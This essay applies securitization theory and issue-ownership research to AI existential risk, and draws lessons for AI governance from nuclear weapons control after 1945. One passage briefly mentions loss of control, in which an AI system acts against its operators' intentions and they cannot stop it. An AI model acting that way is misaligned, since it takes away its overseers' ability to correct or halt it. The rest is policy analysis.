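# AI Existential Risk as a National Security Issue, and What That Changes in AI Governance

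## How an issue becomes a matter of security

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Some AI researchers and company executives believe that artificial intelligence poses one. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that view in a single sentence, which called preventing extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some American agencies with a much narrower duty than preventing human extinction have also taken an interest in AI, whether because of such warnings or for other reasons. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, among the institutions that became involved in overseeing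 AI as Americans came to speak of it as a national security issue.

The NSA is an odd fit for a warning that concerned everyone. It works for one government, keeps most of what it knows secret, and spies on other governments as part of its job. Since the late 1980s, scholars of international relations have studied how issues come to be handled by security agencies, mostly focusing on migration, the environment and health. Their account, securitization theory, has names for the steps in this process.

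### Existential risk and national security

The idea of existential risk dates from the early 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition is a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" (quoted in Hobson and Corry, *Existential security*, 2023). The harm must be both global and terminal, meaning that humanity never recovers. A disaster that causes suffering across the planet but leaves people able to rebuild does not qualify. The critical essay *Endgame Philosophy* points out that genocide does not qualify either, because Bostrom classes the annihilation of one people as a "local terminal" risk.

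National security has a different threshold from existential risk. Ole Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), describes a security problem as one that can undercut the political order within a state, making all other questions irrelevant until the state has dealt with it. Conquest is close to the worst case by that standard, but Bostrom would not count the conquest of one country as an existential risk.

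National security and extinction risk overlap as concerns, because extinction would destroy every nation. But a security agency also has to guard against defeat by a rival, which can lead it to accept a higher risk of extinction. Suppose a government can speed up its AI programme in a way that makes defeat less likely and a worldwide accident somewhat more likely. That may be a good trade for someone whose duty is to the nation, but it is probably a bad one for someone worried about extinction.

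### Securitization as a speech act

Securitization is the process that turns an issue into a matter of security and so justifies measures outside normal politics. Wæver observes that when an official calls a development a security problem, the statement is itself an act, as saying "I promise" is. The official claims a special right to stop the development by whatever means are necessary. Wæver developed this idea with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the main book of the Copenhagen School.

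Their account has five parts, and the case for invading Iraq in 2003 shows all of them. A *securitizing actor* speaks: George W. Bush in the United States, Tony Blair in Britain. The actor points to an *existential threat*, here Saddam Hussein's supposed stock of weapons of mass destruction, and to a *referent object*, the thing in danger and in need of protection, here the nation and its allies. An *audience* has to accept the claim. If it does, the actor can take *extraordinary measures*, in this case a war. ("Existential" is a looser word here than in Bostrom. It means only that the survival of the referent object is at stake, whatever that object happens to be.)

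The weapons did not exist, and *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a survey of the field, opens with this episode as evidence that security issues need not reflect material circumstances. Scholars who use the theory therefore ask how people establish something as a threat and leave aside whether the danger is real. Calling AI "securitized" implies nothing about whether it is dangerous. But if an agency took charge because models really had begun to break into computer networks, a scholar using only this theory could easily miss that reason.

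The weakest part of the scheme is the audience. Buzan and his co-authors insist that securitization happens only "if and when the audience accepts it as such"; until then the actor has merely made a *securitizing move*. But it is unclear who the audience is or how anybody can tell that it has accepted. Williams called the concept "radically underdeveloped", and Wæver has conceded that it needs a better definition. Jackson, who studied trafficking in Central Asia, proposed taking a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, which leaves open how large the change must be. Roe studied Blair's case and found that the British public never gave him its moral support, but Parliament's formal consent was enough.

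Roe's finding matters for AI because the audience that can give an agency new powers is only a president and his advisers, or a few committees of Congress. A warning that persuades a dozen officials may therefore change more than one that persuades most of the public.

### Security as routine

Didier Bigo and other scholars, sometimes grouped as the Paris School, doubt that most issues become matters of security through speeches. They look instead at the daily work of police, border guards and intelligence officers. These professionals share interests and ways of producing knowledge about threats, and they tend to draw new problems into their own field. Bigo traced how migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking came to be grouped as security problems, at the expense of seeing any of them as, say, a question of social inequality. Balzacq found something similar in the European Union's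 systems for exchanging information. As officials linked more databases, the security field grew, and some of the people who worked with the databases became security professionals.

Basaran's study of waiting zones inside airports is the strongest challenge to the 1998 scheme. Ordinary laws created these zones, even though they look like exceptional places. If that is common, emergency measures are a poor test of whether securitization has occurred. AI could become a security issue without a declared emergency, through a testing contract or a clearance requirement that determines who handles the subject.

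### The case for less security

Wæver developed the theory but did not recommend securitization, and his slogan was "less security, more politics!" He argued that those in power can always use the security label to gain control of an issue, and that outsiders have little hope of stopping them because elites decide what counts as a security problem. The opposite process, *desecuritization*, returns an issue to ordinary bargaining. His main example is détente, when Western politicians such as Willy Brandt tried to reassure the communist governments of Eastern Europe so that those governments would have fewer excuses for treating contact with the West as a threat.

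His writing on the environment is closer to the case of AI. Drawing on several other scholars, he gave reasons not to speak of "environmental security". Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, whereas security thinking developed around threats from hostile actors. Calling a problem a security issue also implies a centralised state response, which suits few environmental problems, and it divides the world into us and them, which distracts people from their own contribution to the harm.

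These objections carry over fairly well to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. No government intends such an accident, and because American companies build many of the most capable models, an American agency that looks abroad for the danger will miss a good part of it. The objections apply much less to deliberate misuse, such as a foreign government using a model to attack a power grid. Buzan understood that the security label appeals to people because it signals danger, sets priorities and mobilises people for unprecedented efforts. For the environment, he still leaned towards making producers, consumers and tax officials account for environmental costs.

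In AI, the rules that a securitizing actor wants to set aside may be safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents national security language in the submissions that OpenAI, Google and Amazon made on the federal government's AI Action Plan. It argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security give themselves a nearly irresistible case against regulation, because a choice with several reasonable answers becomes a choice between survival and defeat. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI safety organisations, as well as the companies, have used a purported arms race and speculative existential risks to take decisions about tolerable harm out of democratic hands. This claim is harder to prove, because many of the people who warn of extinction also ask for stricter rules, although their warnings can still help the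 case for deregulation.

### When the referent object is humanity

In the theory, the referent object can be larger than a state. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, call securitization on this scale *macrosecuritization*. The online essay *Against Aschenbrenner* gives the West and Islam as examples. The object can also be humanity as a whole, which is the relevant case for extinction from AI.

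Such moves do not succeed easily. States and similar groups readily see one another as threats, but Buzan and Wæver note that it is difficult to find audiences for claims made on behalf of anything larger. Humanity has no parliament to serve as that audience, as the House of Commons did for Blair, and no outsiders to define itself against, as a nation does. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied past attempts and blamed their failure mainly on rivalry between great powers.

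Hobson and Corry are uneasy about attempts to make protecting humanity a security issue, whether they succeed or fail. Somebody has to decide what humanity is and what protecting it requires, and they fear that in practice this would fall to "a global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states. They cite a later paper by Bostrom, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", as an example of where such thinking can lead. In their reading, its logic leads to pervasive surveillance of the whole planet.

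National and global security can also align. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a state that fears a biological attack on its own population and makes its AI developers limit what their models can do in biology, which also makes everyone else a little safer. Or a government might order companies to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that China cannot copy them. This would also make the weights harder for terrorists to steal. But the same concern for the nation can lead a government to militarise the technology and race for it, and in the extreme case a rival might bomb its data centres before it could finish. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how a government frames the threat and responds to it.

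### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

The table sorts these frames by style, using a scheme by Rhinard and colleagues that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted for their work on AI. The last row adds an invented sentence in each style.

| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
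| What the speaker asks for | Defence against an external threat | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goods |
| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution, including safety margins | Trade-offs |
| A sentence about AI | "China will use superintelligence against us unless we build it first, and no regulator may stand in the way." | "Future models could help amateurs make pathogens, so developers should test every model before release." | "A testing rule should prevent more harm than it costs small firms to comply." |

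Whether a statement is risk-based or threat-based does not depend on its referent object. In a 2024 statement from Beijing, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, referred to existential risks to humanity and proposed research and a prudent international regime. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class this statement as risk-based. They class the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 as threat-based because it warns of extinction, calls for urgent action and mentions AI alongside nuclear war, though this classification is debatable.

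 The sentence names no adversary and asks for no exceptional power, and pandemics, its other comparison, are largely the business of health ministries.

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, objects to the name of the middle column. He argues that risk politics is not a kind of securitization, because it deals with the conditions that make harm possible and leads to long-term precaution. Research on climate change partly supports him. According to *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), apocalyptic images are frequent in global climate debates but rarely lead to extraordinary measures, and they mostly advance routine risk management. Frightening language about AI therefore does not prove that emergency powers will follow. Risk management also has drawbacks, since it has no natural end and can make insecurity seem permanent.

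A measure alone is not enough to tell whether an issue is being handled as a matter of security. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Aviation and pharmaceutical companies have similar duties, which are treated as ordinary regulation rather than emergency measures.

### Five questions for every case

Alarming quotations are thus weak evidence, and so are the successful examples that most of the securitization literature offers. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the narrative of catastrophic AI already shapes policy decisions and creates political lock-in. They may be right, but showing that the narrative has these effects requires comparing it with other possible causes. Asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

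1. **Who warned, and of what?** A scientist who warns of extinction and a general who warns of Chinese hackers are making different moves, even if both talk about AI.
2. **What did they want to protect?** The answer may change along the way, so that a warning on behalf of humanity ends in a measure on behalf of the United States.
3. **Which body gained authority?** It also matters who granted it, since that person or committee was the audience that counted.
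4. **How did the rules change?** This covers scope (which dangers count), secrecy, participation (who has a say), bindingness (whether companies must comply) and cooperation with foreign governments.
5. **What else could explain the change?** The main rivals are demonstrated cyber capability and competition with China. An agency's standing claim to an issue may matter as well. If officials would have done the same without any talk of extinction, the warnings did not cause the transfer.

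## Political issue ownership and what it says about agencies

Securitization theory describes how an issue becomes a matter of security, but it explains less about why one agency rather than another ends up in charge. Political scientists who study elections have asked a similar question about parties. Voters tend to see certain problems as belonging to one party, and that party does well when voters worry about those problems. Researchers call this issue ownership.

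### How parties come to own issues

American voters have generally trusted Republicans more on taxes, crime and national security, and Democrats more on health care, education and the environment. *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) bases a theory of voting on these reputations. In this theory, a party earns its reputation on a problem through "a history of attention, initiative, and innovation" that convinces voters it is more committed than its rival to addressing the problem. Campaigns then work mainly by changing which issues voters think about. A Republican who gets people thinking about crime does not need to win an argument about crime policy, because people who worry about crime already lean towards his party.

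Petrocik tested this on the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports, voters' accounts of the important problems, and their votes. Candidates stressed different problems, and the results followed the problems voters cared about. The finding about candidates has held up less well. Egan, in *Partisan Priorities* (2013), cites later research in which rival candidates converge on whatever issues voters consider important.

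Issue ownership can mean two things, which Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) were the first to measure separately, in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*. *Competence ownership* is the belief that a party is best able to handle an issue. *Associative ownership* only means that the party comes to mind first when a voter thinks of the issue. In a large web panel of Flemish voters in 2009, 95% associated the environment with the Greens, but only 59% rated the Greens most suitable to handle it, alone or tied with another party. Competence ownership affected votes directly, while associative ownership affected them only when the voter thought the issue important, and even then by no more than a few percentage points on average.

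Parties also find it hard to take over issues that voters associate with a rival. In an online experiment in Belgium, reported in *Steal me if you can!* (Tresch, Lefevere and Walgrave, 2015), parties' messages failed to do this. A party could strengthen its association with its own issue, but only briefly, and only if its reputation on that issue was not already very strong.

### What owners do with their issues

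Egan studied four decades of American surveys, laws and budgets and found that parties own the issues they prioritize with major laws and federal money, which voters notice. National conditions on an issue do not detectably improve when its owner is in power, and voters do not particularly like the owner's policies. Prioritizing an issue also makes ownership durable. Most of the issues that each party owned in the 1970s were still its own when Egan wrote.

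A party's lawmakers also respond less to shifts in public opinion on the issues their party owns, because its activists are most rigid about those issues. In an April 2012 CNN poll, for example, 72% of Americans wanted people who earned a million dollars or more to pay at least 30% of it in income tax. The budget that House Republicans had passed that March would have lowered the top rate from 35% to 25%, and all but six of the 242 House Republicans had signed a pledge never to raise income tax rates.

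If agencies resemble parties in this respect, an agency's reputation for dealing with a danger is poor evidence that the agency will deal with the danger well, though better evidence that it will spend money on it.

Egan limits the theory of issue ownership to what he calls consensus issues, on which nearly everyone shares the goal, such as clean air or safe streets. It does not apply to abortion or guns, where no position pleases everybody. The theory should fit a debate about AI safety better than one about whether to slow down, because preventing an AI catastrophe looks like a consensus issue and how fast to build AI does not.

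### How a new image brings in a new institution

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who study how governments change course, define a *policy image* as the mixture of facts and emotion through which people understand an issue, and a *venue* as an institution with authority to decide on it. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes a *policy monopoly*, in which one group of specialists can keep control of an issue for years with the support of a simple, attractive image. Civilian nuclear power had such a monopoly while Americans associated the technology with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage.

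When the image of a technical issue changes, officials who had stayed away from it feel qualified to act, and they may insist on new rules and institutions. Those institutions usually outlast public attention. A change of image opened nuclear power, which had been a closed field, to outsiders. Seeing AI as a security issue could instead close a field in which academics, companies and civilian agencies have all taken part.

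In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings all rose together, and between 1969 and 1972 federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms. Baumgartner and colleagues say that nobody can tell whether coverage, concern or hearings were the primary cause, because each reinforced the others. Causes are hard to separate for AI too, since warnings, news coverage and official interest have often grown at the same time.

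### From parties to agencies

Applied to agencies, these ideas suggest that when a scientist, a company or a senator draws attention to a danger, officials who then feel they have to act will give authority or money to a body that already deals with dangers of that kind. The person who gave the warning may never have wanted this. A researcher who warns that terrorists could misuse a model is, in effect, helping the counter-terrorism agencies, much as a candidate who talks about crime helps the party known for being tough on it.

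The agency then describes the danger in terms of what it can do about it. This can happen without bad faith, because its staff know certain methods, its budget pays for them and its legal powers cover them. An agency that defends computer networks, for example, will tend to see a dangerous model as a threat to networks. This description guides which tests the agency runs and which dangers it finds, and the findings strengthen its claim to the issue.

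The Belgian distinction between association and competence also applies to agencies. When a president hears that an AI system could attack the country, the first agency he thinks of may lack the people who could tell whether the system would do so. That agency may still get the job because he associates it with the threat.

Much depends on how officials describe a test result. Suppose testers find that a new model can guide people with no laboratory training through several of the hard steps in growing a dangerous virus. Officials could accurately describe this result in three ways.

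| Description | Body in charge | Instruments | Who learns of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health: an outbreak could start this way | The health department and its disease-control agency | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, disease surveillance, vaccine stocks | Hospitals, laboratories and foreign health ministries |
| Product safety: the product has a dangerous defect | A civilian regulator, perhaps with tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body | Tests before release, a compulsory fix or withdrawal, liability for the developer | The public, except for trade secrets |
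| Security: an enemy could use the model as a weapon | Intelligence and defence agencies | Classified tests, limits on access and exports, surveillance of suspects | Officials with clearances and a few company employees |

None of these bodies would publish the steps for growing the virus, but they would differ on whether to tell outsiders that the model failed the test. A health department has a reason to warn other countries, because an outbreak abroad would spread. An intelligence agency has a reason to keep the result secret, because an enemy would learn from a warning which model to steal.

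The agencies would also miss different things. The security agencies would look for hostile users and could easily miss a careless student who starts an outbreak by accident. The product regulator would catch the defect in this model but could do little about a foreign one that anyone can download. Screening DNA orders would work whichever model the customer had used. But only the intelligence agencies are likely to know whether a group is trying to make the virus, which may be the most useful fact. A sensible government would use all three approaches, and which agency owns the issue would matter mainly when the approaches conflict.

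### How far agencies resemble parties

Some of the differences make an agency's claim to an issue firmer than a party's. A party owns an issue only in voters' minds, and its rivals are free to talk about it too. An agency may have an exclusive legal mandate, and other agencies may break the law if they do its work. Its work may also be classified. Egan found that most Americans pay too little attention to national conditions to credit or blame parties correctly, but even an attentive outsider cannot check how well an agency has done classified work. The officials who could take the issue away may also depend on the agency's own account of the threat.

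Other differences weaken the claim. A president can sometimes move an issue between agencies with a signature, though an assignment made by statute is harder to undo, while parties cannot easily take issues from each other. Because a president or a legislature assigns the issue, an agency's standing with a few officials matters more than its reputation with the public, and a president who distrusts the obvious agency can choose another.

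Agencies also have different motives from parties. They do not stand for election, so an issue's salience wins them no votes. It can bring them money, staff and authority, but also blame if something goes wrong, and a new duty takes experts away from existing duties. An agency might well refuse a new task for these reasons, though it would be strange for a party to refuse a good reputation. If a president imposed a task on an agency that resisted it, bureaucratic ambition would be a misleading explanation of how the agency came to have it.

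On balance, the analogy explains what happens after an agency receives an issue more convincingly than it explains why that agency was chosen. The choice may depend on one president's preferences, but afterwards the staff, budgets and clearances are in place and work in much the same way under any president.

### What to look for in the cases

If the analogy holds, an agency should keep an issue after the alarm that first involved it has faded. This prediction helps distinguish between ownership and models' demonstrated cyber capability as explanations for the agency's role. An agency that took charge only because models could break into computer networks should lose influence if defenders catch up, and it should have no special role in judging whether a model could help make a biological virus. If its role survives such changes or spreads to other dangers, ownership is the better explanation.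 A quick transfer of the issue to another body, with no change in the danger, would be evidence against ownership.

A rule's scope is also likely to narrow to what the agency in charge knows. A warning might cover extinction, accidents, pathogens and cyberattacks but lead to a rule that covers only cyberattacks. That alone would prove little, since the evidence may have been strongest for cyberattacks. Stronger support would come from a case in which officials had good evidence of another danger, but the rule left it out because the agency had no way to measure it.

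Finally, when an issue gets a new owner, we should expect other claimants, such as scientists, civilian regulators, public-interest groups or foreign governments, to lose access. Researchers can check this by comparing who could test models, read results or attend meetings before and after the change. Secrecy alone could cause the same loss. But the prediction would be wrong if a new owner kept sharing results with its rivals.

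None of these predictions is specific to security agencies. A consumer regulator that owned AI as an issue would also be expected to hold on to it, interpret it narrowly and crowd out others. If civilian owners do behave this way, security does not explain all of the narrowing.

### Whether framing changes what the public wants

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: catastrophic risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause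 a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than a catastrophe throughout the experiments.

One exception came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, so it may have been due to chance.

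This is good evidence about what ordinary people worry about after reading a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about government. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a congressional committee has limited time for hearings, and Baumgartner and colleagues describe Congress and the presidency as able to take up only a few prominent issues at a time. Extinction warnings could therefore draw government attention away from other harms even if the public remains just as worried about them.

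Extinction warnings may not be very good at rousing the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, reports that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. Some of the researchers are campaign communicators with a professional interest in the result, so it needs independent replication. If they are right, extinction warnings that changed policy probably did so by persuading officials directly, without much public pressure.

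Few experiments have tested national security frames for AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one from June 2018, in which some Americans read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and others read that an arms race could increase the risk of catastrophe. The experiment predates ChatGPT by years, so it is a poor guide to how people would react now.

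A more recent poll, *The AI Safety Majority* by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute (AIPI), measured support for federal oversight of advanced AI under eight wordings. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78% for the most popular wording. Some questions made people choose between two options and others asked only for support or opposition, so the 19-point gap can't be attributed to the words "national security" alone. The 1,007 likely voters also came from opt-in web panels, which are less reliable than random samples (AIPI, *AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026).

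Better evidence comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules, which varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or companies enforced them, and whether they were national or international. People preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI in the workplace, but wanted governments to enforce the rules for policing and warfare. Their preference for international rules was also strongest for warfare, which counts against the view that a military subject naturally belongs to a national agency.

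However, the experiment compared different uses of AI, not different descriptions of one danger. Support for international rules also varied by country. Across all subjects, American respondents had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, good educations and professional jobs put less weight than others on safety and more on government authority. Senior officials mostly come from that group, so their views may differ from the public's in the same way.

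Rivalry with China is the security theme that pollsters have covered best. In a RAND survey, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, most people rated American dominance in AI as highly important to the national interest. But when pollsters make voters choose between speed and caution, most choose caution. Eight in ten preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China in a December 2025 poll that Fox News reported in *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*. In April 2026, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Americans seem to want to lead in AI as long as they don't have to give up safety for it. That gives limited support to the race narrative, the claim that the United States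 must reach advanced AI before China and that delay is therefore the main danger.

### Neither party owns AI

Polls on which party would handle AI better have been close, and the leading party has varied. In an NBC News survey from late February and early March, reported in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), 20% of voters chose the Republicans, 19% chose the Democrats, 33% said neither was doing a good job, and 24% said they were about the same. In April, the Democrats led 51% to 46% in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*. In September, the Republicans led 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll, reported in Chinese in World Journal's *紐時民調：選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨*. The Fox News and Siena leads were within the margin of error. The NBC survey may be the most informative because it let voters choose neither party, and 57% did.

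Concern about AI has started to follow party lines, though. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2026, it was 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Most of the change came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Egan's research suggests that a party gains its reputation on an issue by first making it a priority, so the Democrats could come to own AI if they spent money and passed laws on it as well as worrying about it.

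There is wide agreement on the goal. In an AP-NORC poll taken as the 2026 midterm elections approached, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly fewer than half said the same about competition with China. There is much less agreement on who should do the job. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28% of voters chose the tech industry itself.

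## Nuclear weapons after 1945

A security agency was in charge of the atomic bomb from the start. By the time the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, its Army had been running the Manhattan Project for three years. The project was so secret that Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president that April. Many of the scientists who warned that the bomb threatened everyone wanted to end military control of it. They partly succeeded in 1946, when Congress gave atomic energy to a civilian commission and the United Nations began to discuss whether an international body should own it instead. By 1950 the Soviet Union had a bomb and Truman had ordered work on a much more powerful one.

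### The scientists' warnings

The physicist Leo Szilard gave two different warnings about the atomic bomb. In 1939 he drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, telling President Roosevelt that a new type of bomb might be possible and hinting that a rival, Germany, was working on it. The letter helped to start the American programme. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, Szilard circulated a petition against dropping the bomb on Japan because he feared an era of destruction on an unimaginable scale.

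Leo Szilard urged other physicists to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success and that the secrecy he promoted probably contributed to later censorship.

In 1944, Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about the future of humanity and argued for international control of nuclear weapons. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it. They refused, and agreed in writing to have Bohr's activities investigated in case he leaked information to the Russians.

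Such ideas received more attention after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose work Hatz also covers, describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which influential people seriously considered giving up a monopoly on the bomb. Proposals that would normally have sounded naive gained attention because the weapon was so spectacular and the international situation so tense.

### The plan for international control

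In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the deputy head of the State Department, asked a panel of consultants how international control of atomic energy could work. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the panel, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, contributed many of its ideas. The Acheson–Lilienthal report came out in March.

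The consultants concluded that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that generates electricity also makes plutonium, which can go into a bomb, so an inspector who visits a national reactor cannot tell how the country intends to use the plutonium. They therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a country's intentions, because a national plant for making bomb material would be illegal whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would not be helpless.

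Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN. On 14 June 1946, Baruch opened by telling the delegates that they had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) uses this line as its epigraph. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

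Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy its stocks within three months, and controls would come later. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. By 1948 the talks had failed.

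Each government had reason to object to the other's proposal, because the order of steps would have left it exposed while the plan was being carried out. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, the Soviet Union saw the American plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. It would have had to stop learning how to build a bomb, while the Americans kept their bombs for an unstated period and the knowledge of how to build them after that. Foreign managers would also have worked inside its closed economy, under a UN in which Washington had most of the votes. For the Americans, Gromyko's offer meant giving up their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check, while the Soviet Union had a much larger army in Europe.

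Better terms probably would not have saved the plan. Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin, who in August 1945 had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, seems never to have considered it. The scientists had won over a good part of the American public and some senior officials, but the decision rested with Truman and Stalin.

### Civilian control under the 1946 Act

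The scientists had more success at home. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving military officers help run atomic energy. Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against it, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control. Then, in February 1946, the public learned that a Soviet spy ring in Canada had obtained atomic information. Senators rewrote McMahon's bill and renamed its "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information".

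Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. It put five civilians in charge of a new Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all the fissionable material in the country. A committee of officers advised the commission on military matters. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material for power. This information was secret, whoever had produced it, unless the commission decided to release it. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate anyone the commission wanted to employ. Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

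Britain, which had helped to build the bomb, lost access to American work and started its own programme. American secrecy was less effective against the Soviet Union, whose spies had already infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy also damaged the US government's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation needed.

The decision about the hydrogen bomb shows how this worked. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build it, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "a danger to humanity as a whole". Most of the commissioners also opposed going ahead. But the advice was classified, and Truman made his decision in January 1950 after consulting a committee of three. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing that examined his opposition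 to the hydrogen bomb.

Civilian ownership made some difference, since an Army agency would probably not have given the president so much advice against a weapon. But the civilian commission built the country's nuclear arsenal and enforced secrecy as strictly as many generals would have wished. The restrictions came from the Act and from fear of the Soviet Union, and they applied to whoever ran the agency. Warnings about the danger to humanity helped determine who owned atomic energy, but rivalry and spying had more influence on the rules.

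### Sears's explanation

Nathan Sears's doctoral dissertation examined ten attempts at macrosecuritization, meaning efforts to have an issue treated as a security threat to all humanity. Four at least partly succeeded: limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, banning biological weapons, and responding to nuclear winter and the ozone hole. Six failed: international control of atomic energy, the later campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI. Sears blamed great-power rivalry for past failures to protect humanity. His three detailed case studies were the attempt to control atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI.

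Sears counted an attempt as a failure if a speaker with some claim to legitimacy called the issue an existential threat to humanity and proposed an extraordinary response, but states did too little to reduce or remove the danger. Success depended on agreement among the great powers. His abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*, describes two competing narratives. In "humanity securitization" the great powers see a common danger, which leaves room for agreement. In "national securitization" each sees the others as the danger and puts its own power first.

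Sears proposed that three conditions affect which narrative prevails: the stability of the distribution of power, the influence and interests of the domestic groups promoting each narrative, and leaders' own beliefs about the threat. All three were unfavourable in 1946. The American monopoly was clearly temporary, the scientists had far less political experience than the armed services, and neither Truman nor Stalin was convinced. Sears's theory fits the case well, but that is to be expected because he built it partly from this case.

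Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, put more weight on the structure of international politics. They studied nuclear weapons and climate change and found that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or regard them as permanent. Even a persuasive speaker will struggle to get emergency action from leaders who see a danger this way.

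### Why the weapons stayed

The failure of 1946 does not explain why governments still have nuclear weapons decades after learning what a large nuclear war could do. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, addresses this question by giving two conditions under which a dangerous technology becomes hard to remove.

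When a technology is new, people disagree about how dangerous it is. In mid-1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen atomic bombs. They could destroy cities, but the claim that nuclear weapons threatened all of humanity was a forecast, and reasonable people could doubt it. By the time the arsenals were large enough to remove that doubt, armed services, laboratories and alliances depended on them. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before people know what harm it will do, and is hard to change by the time they know.

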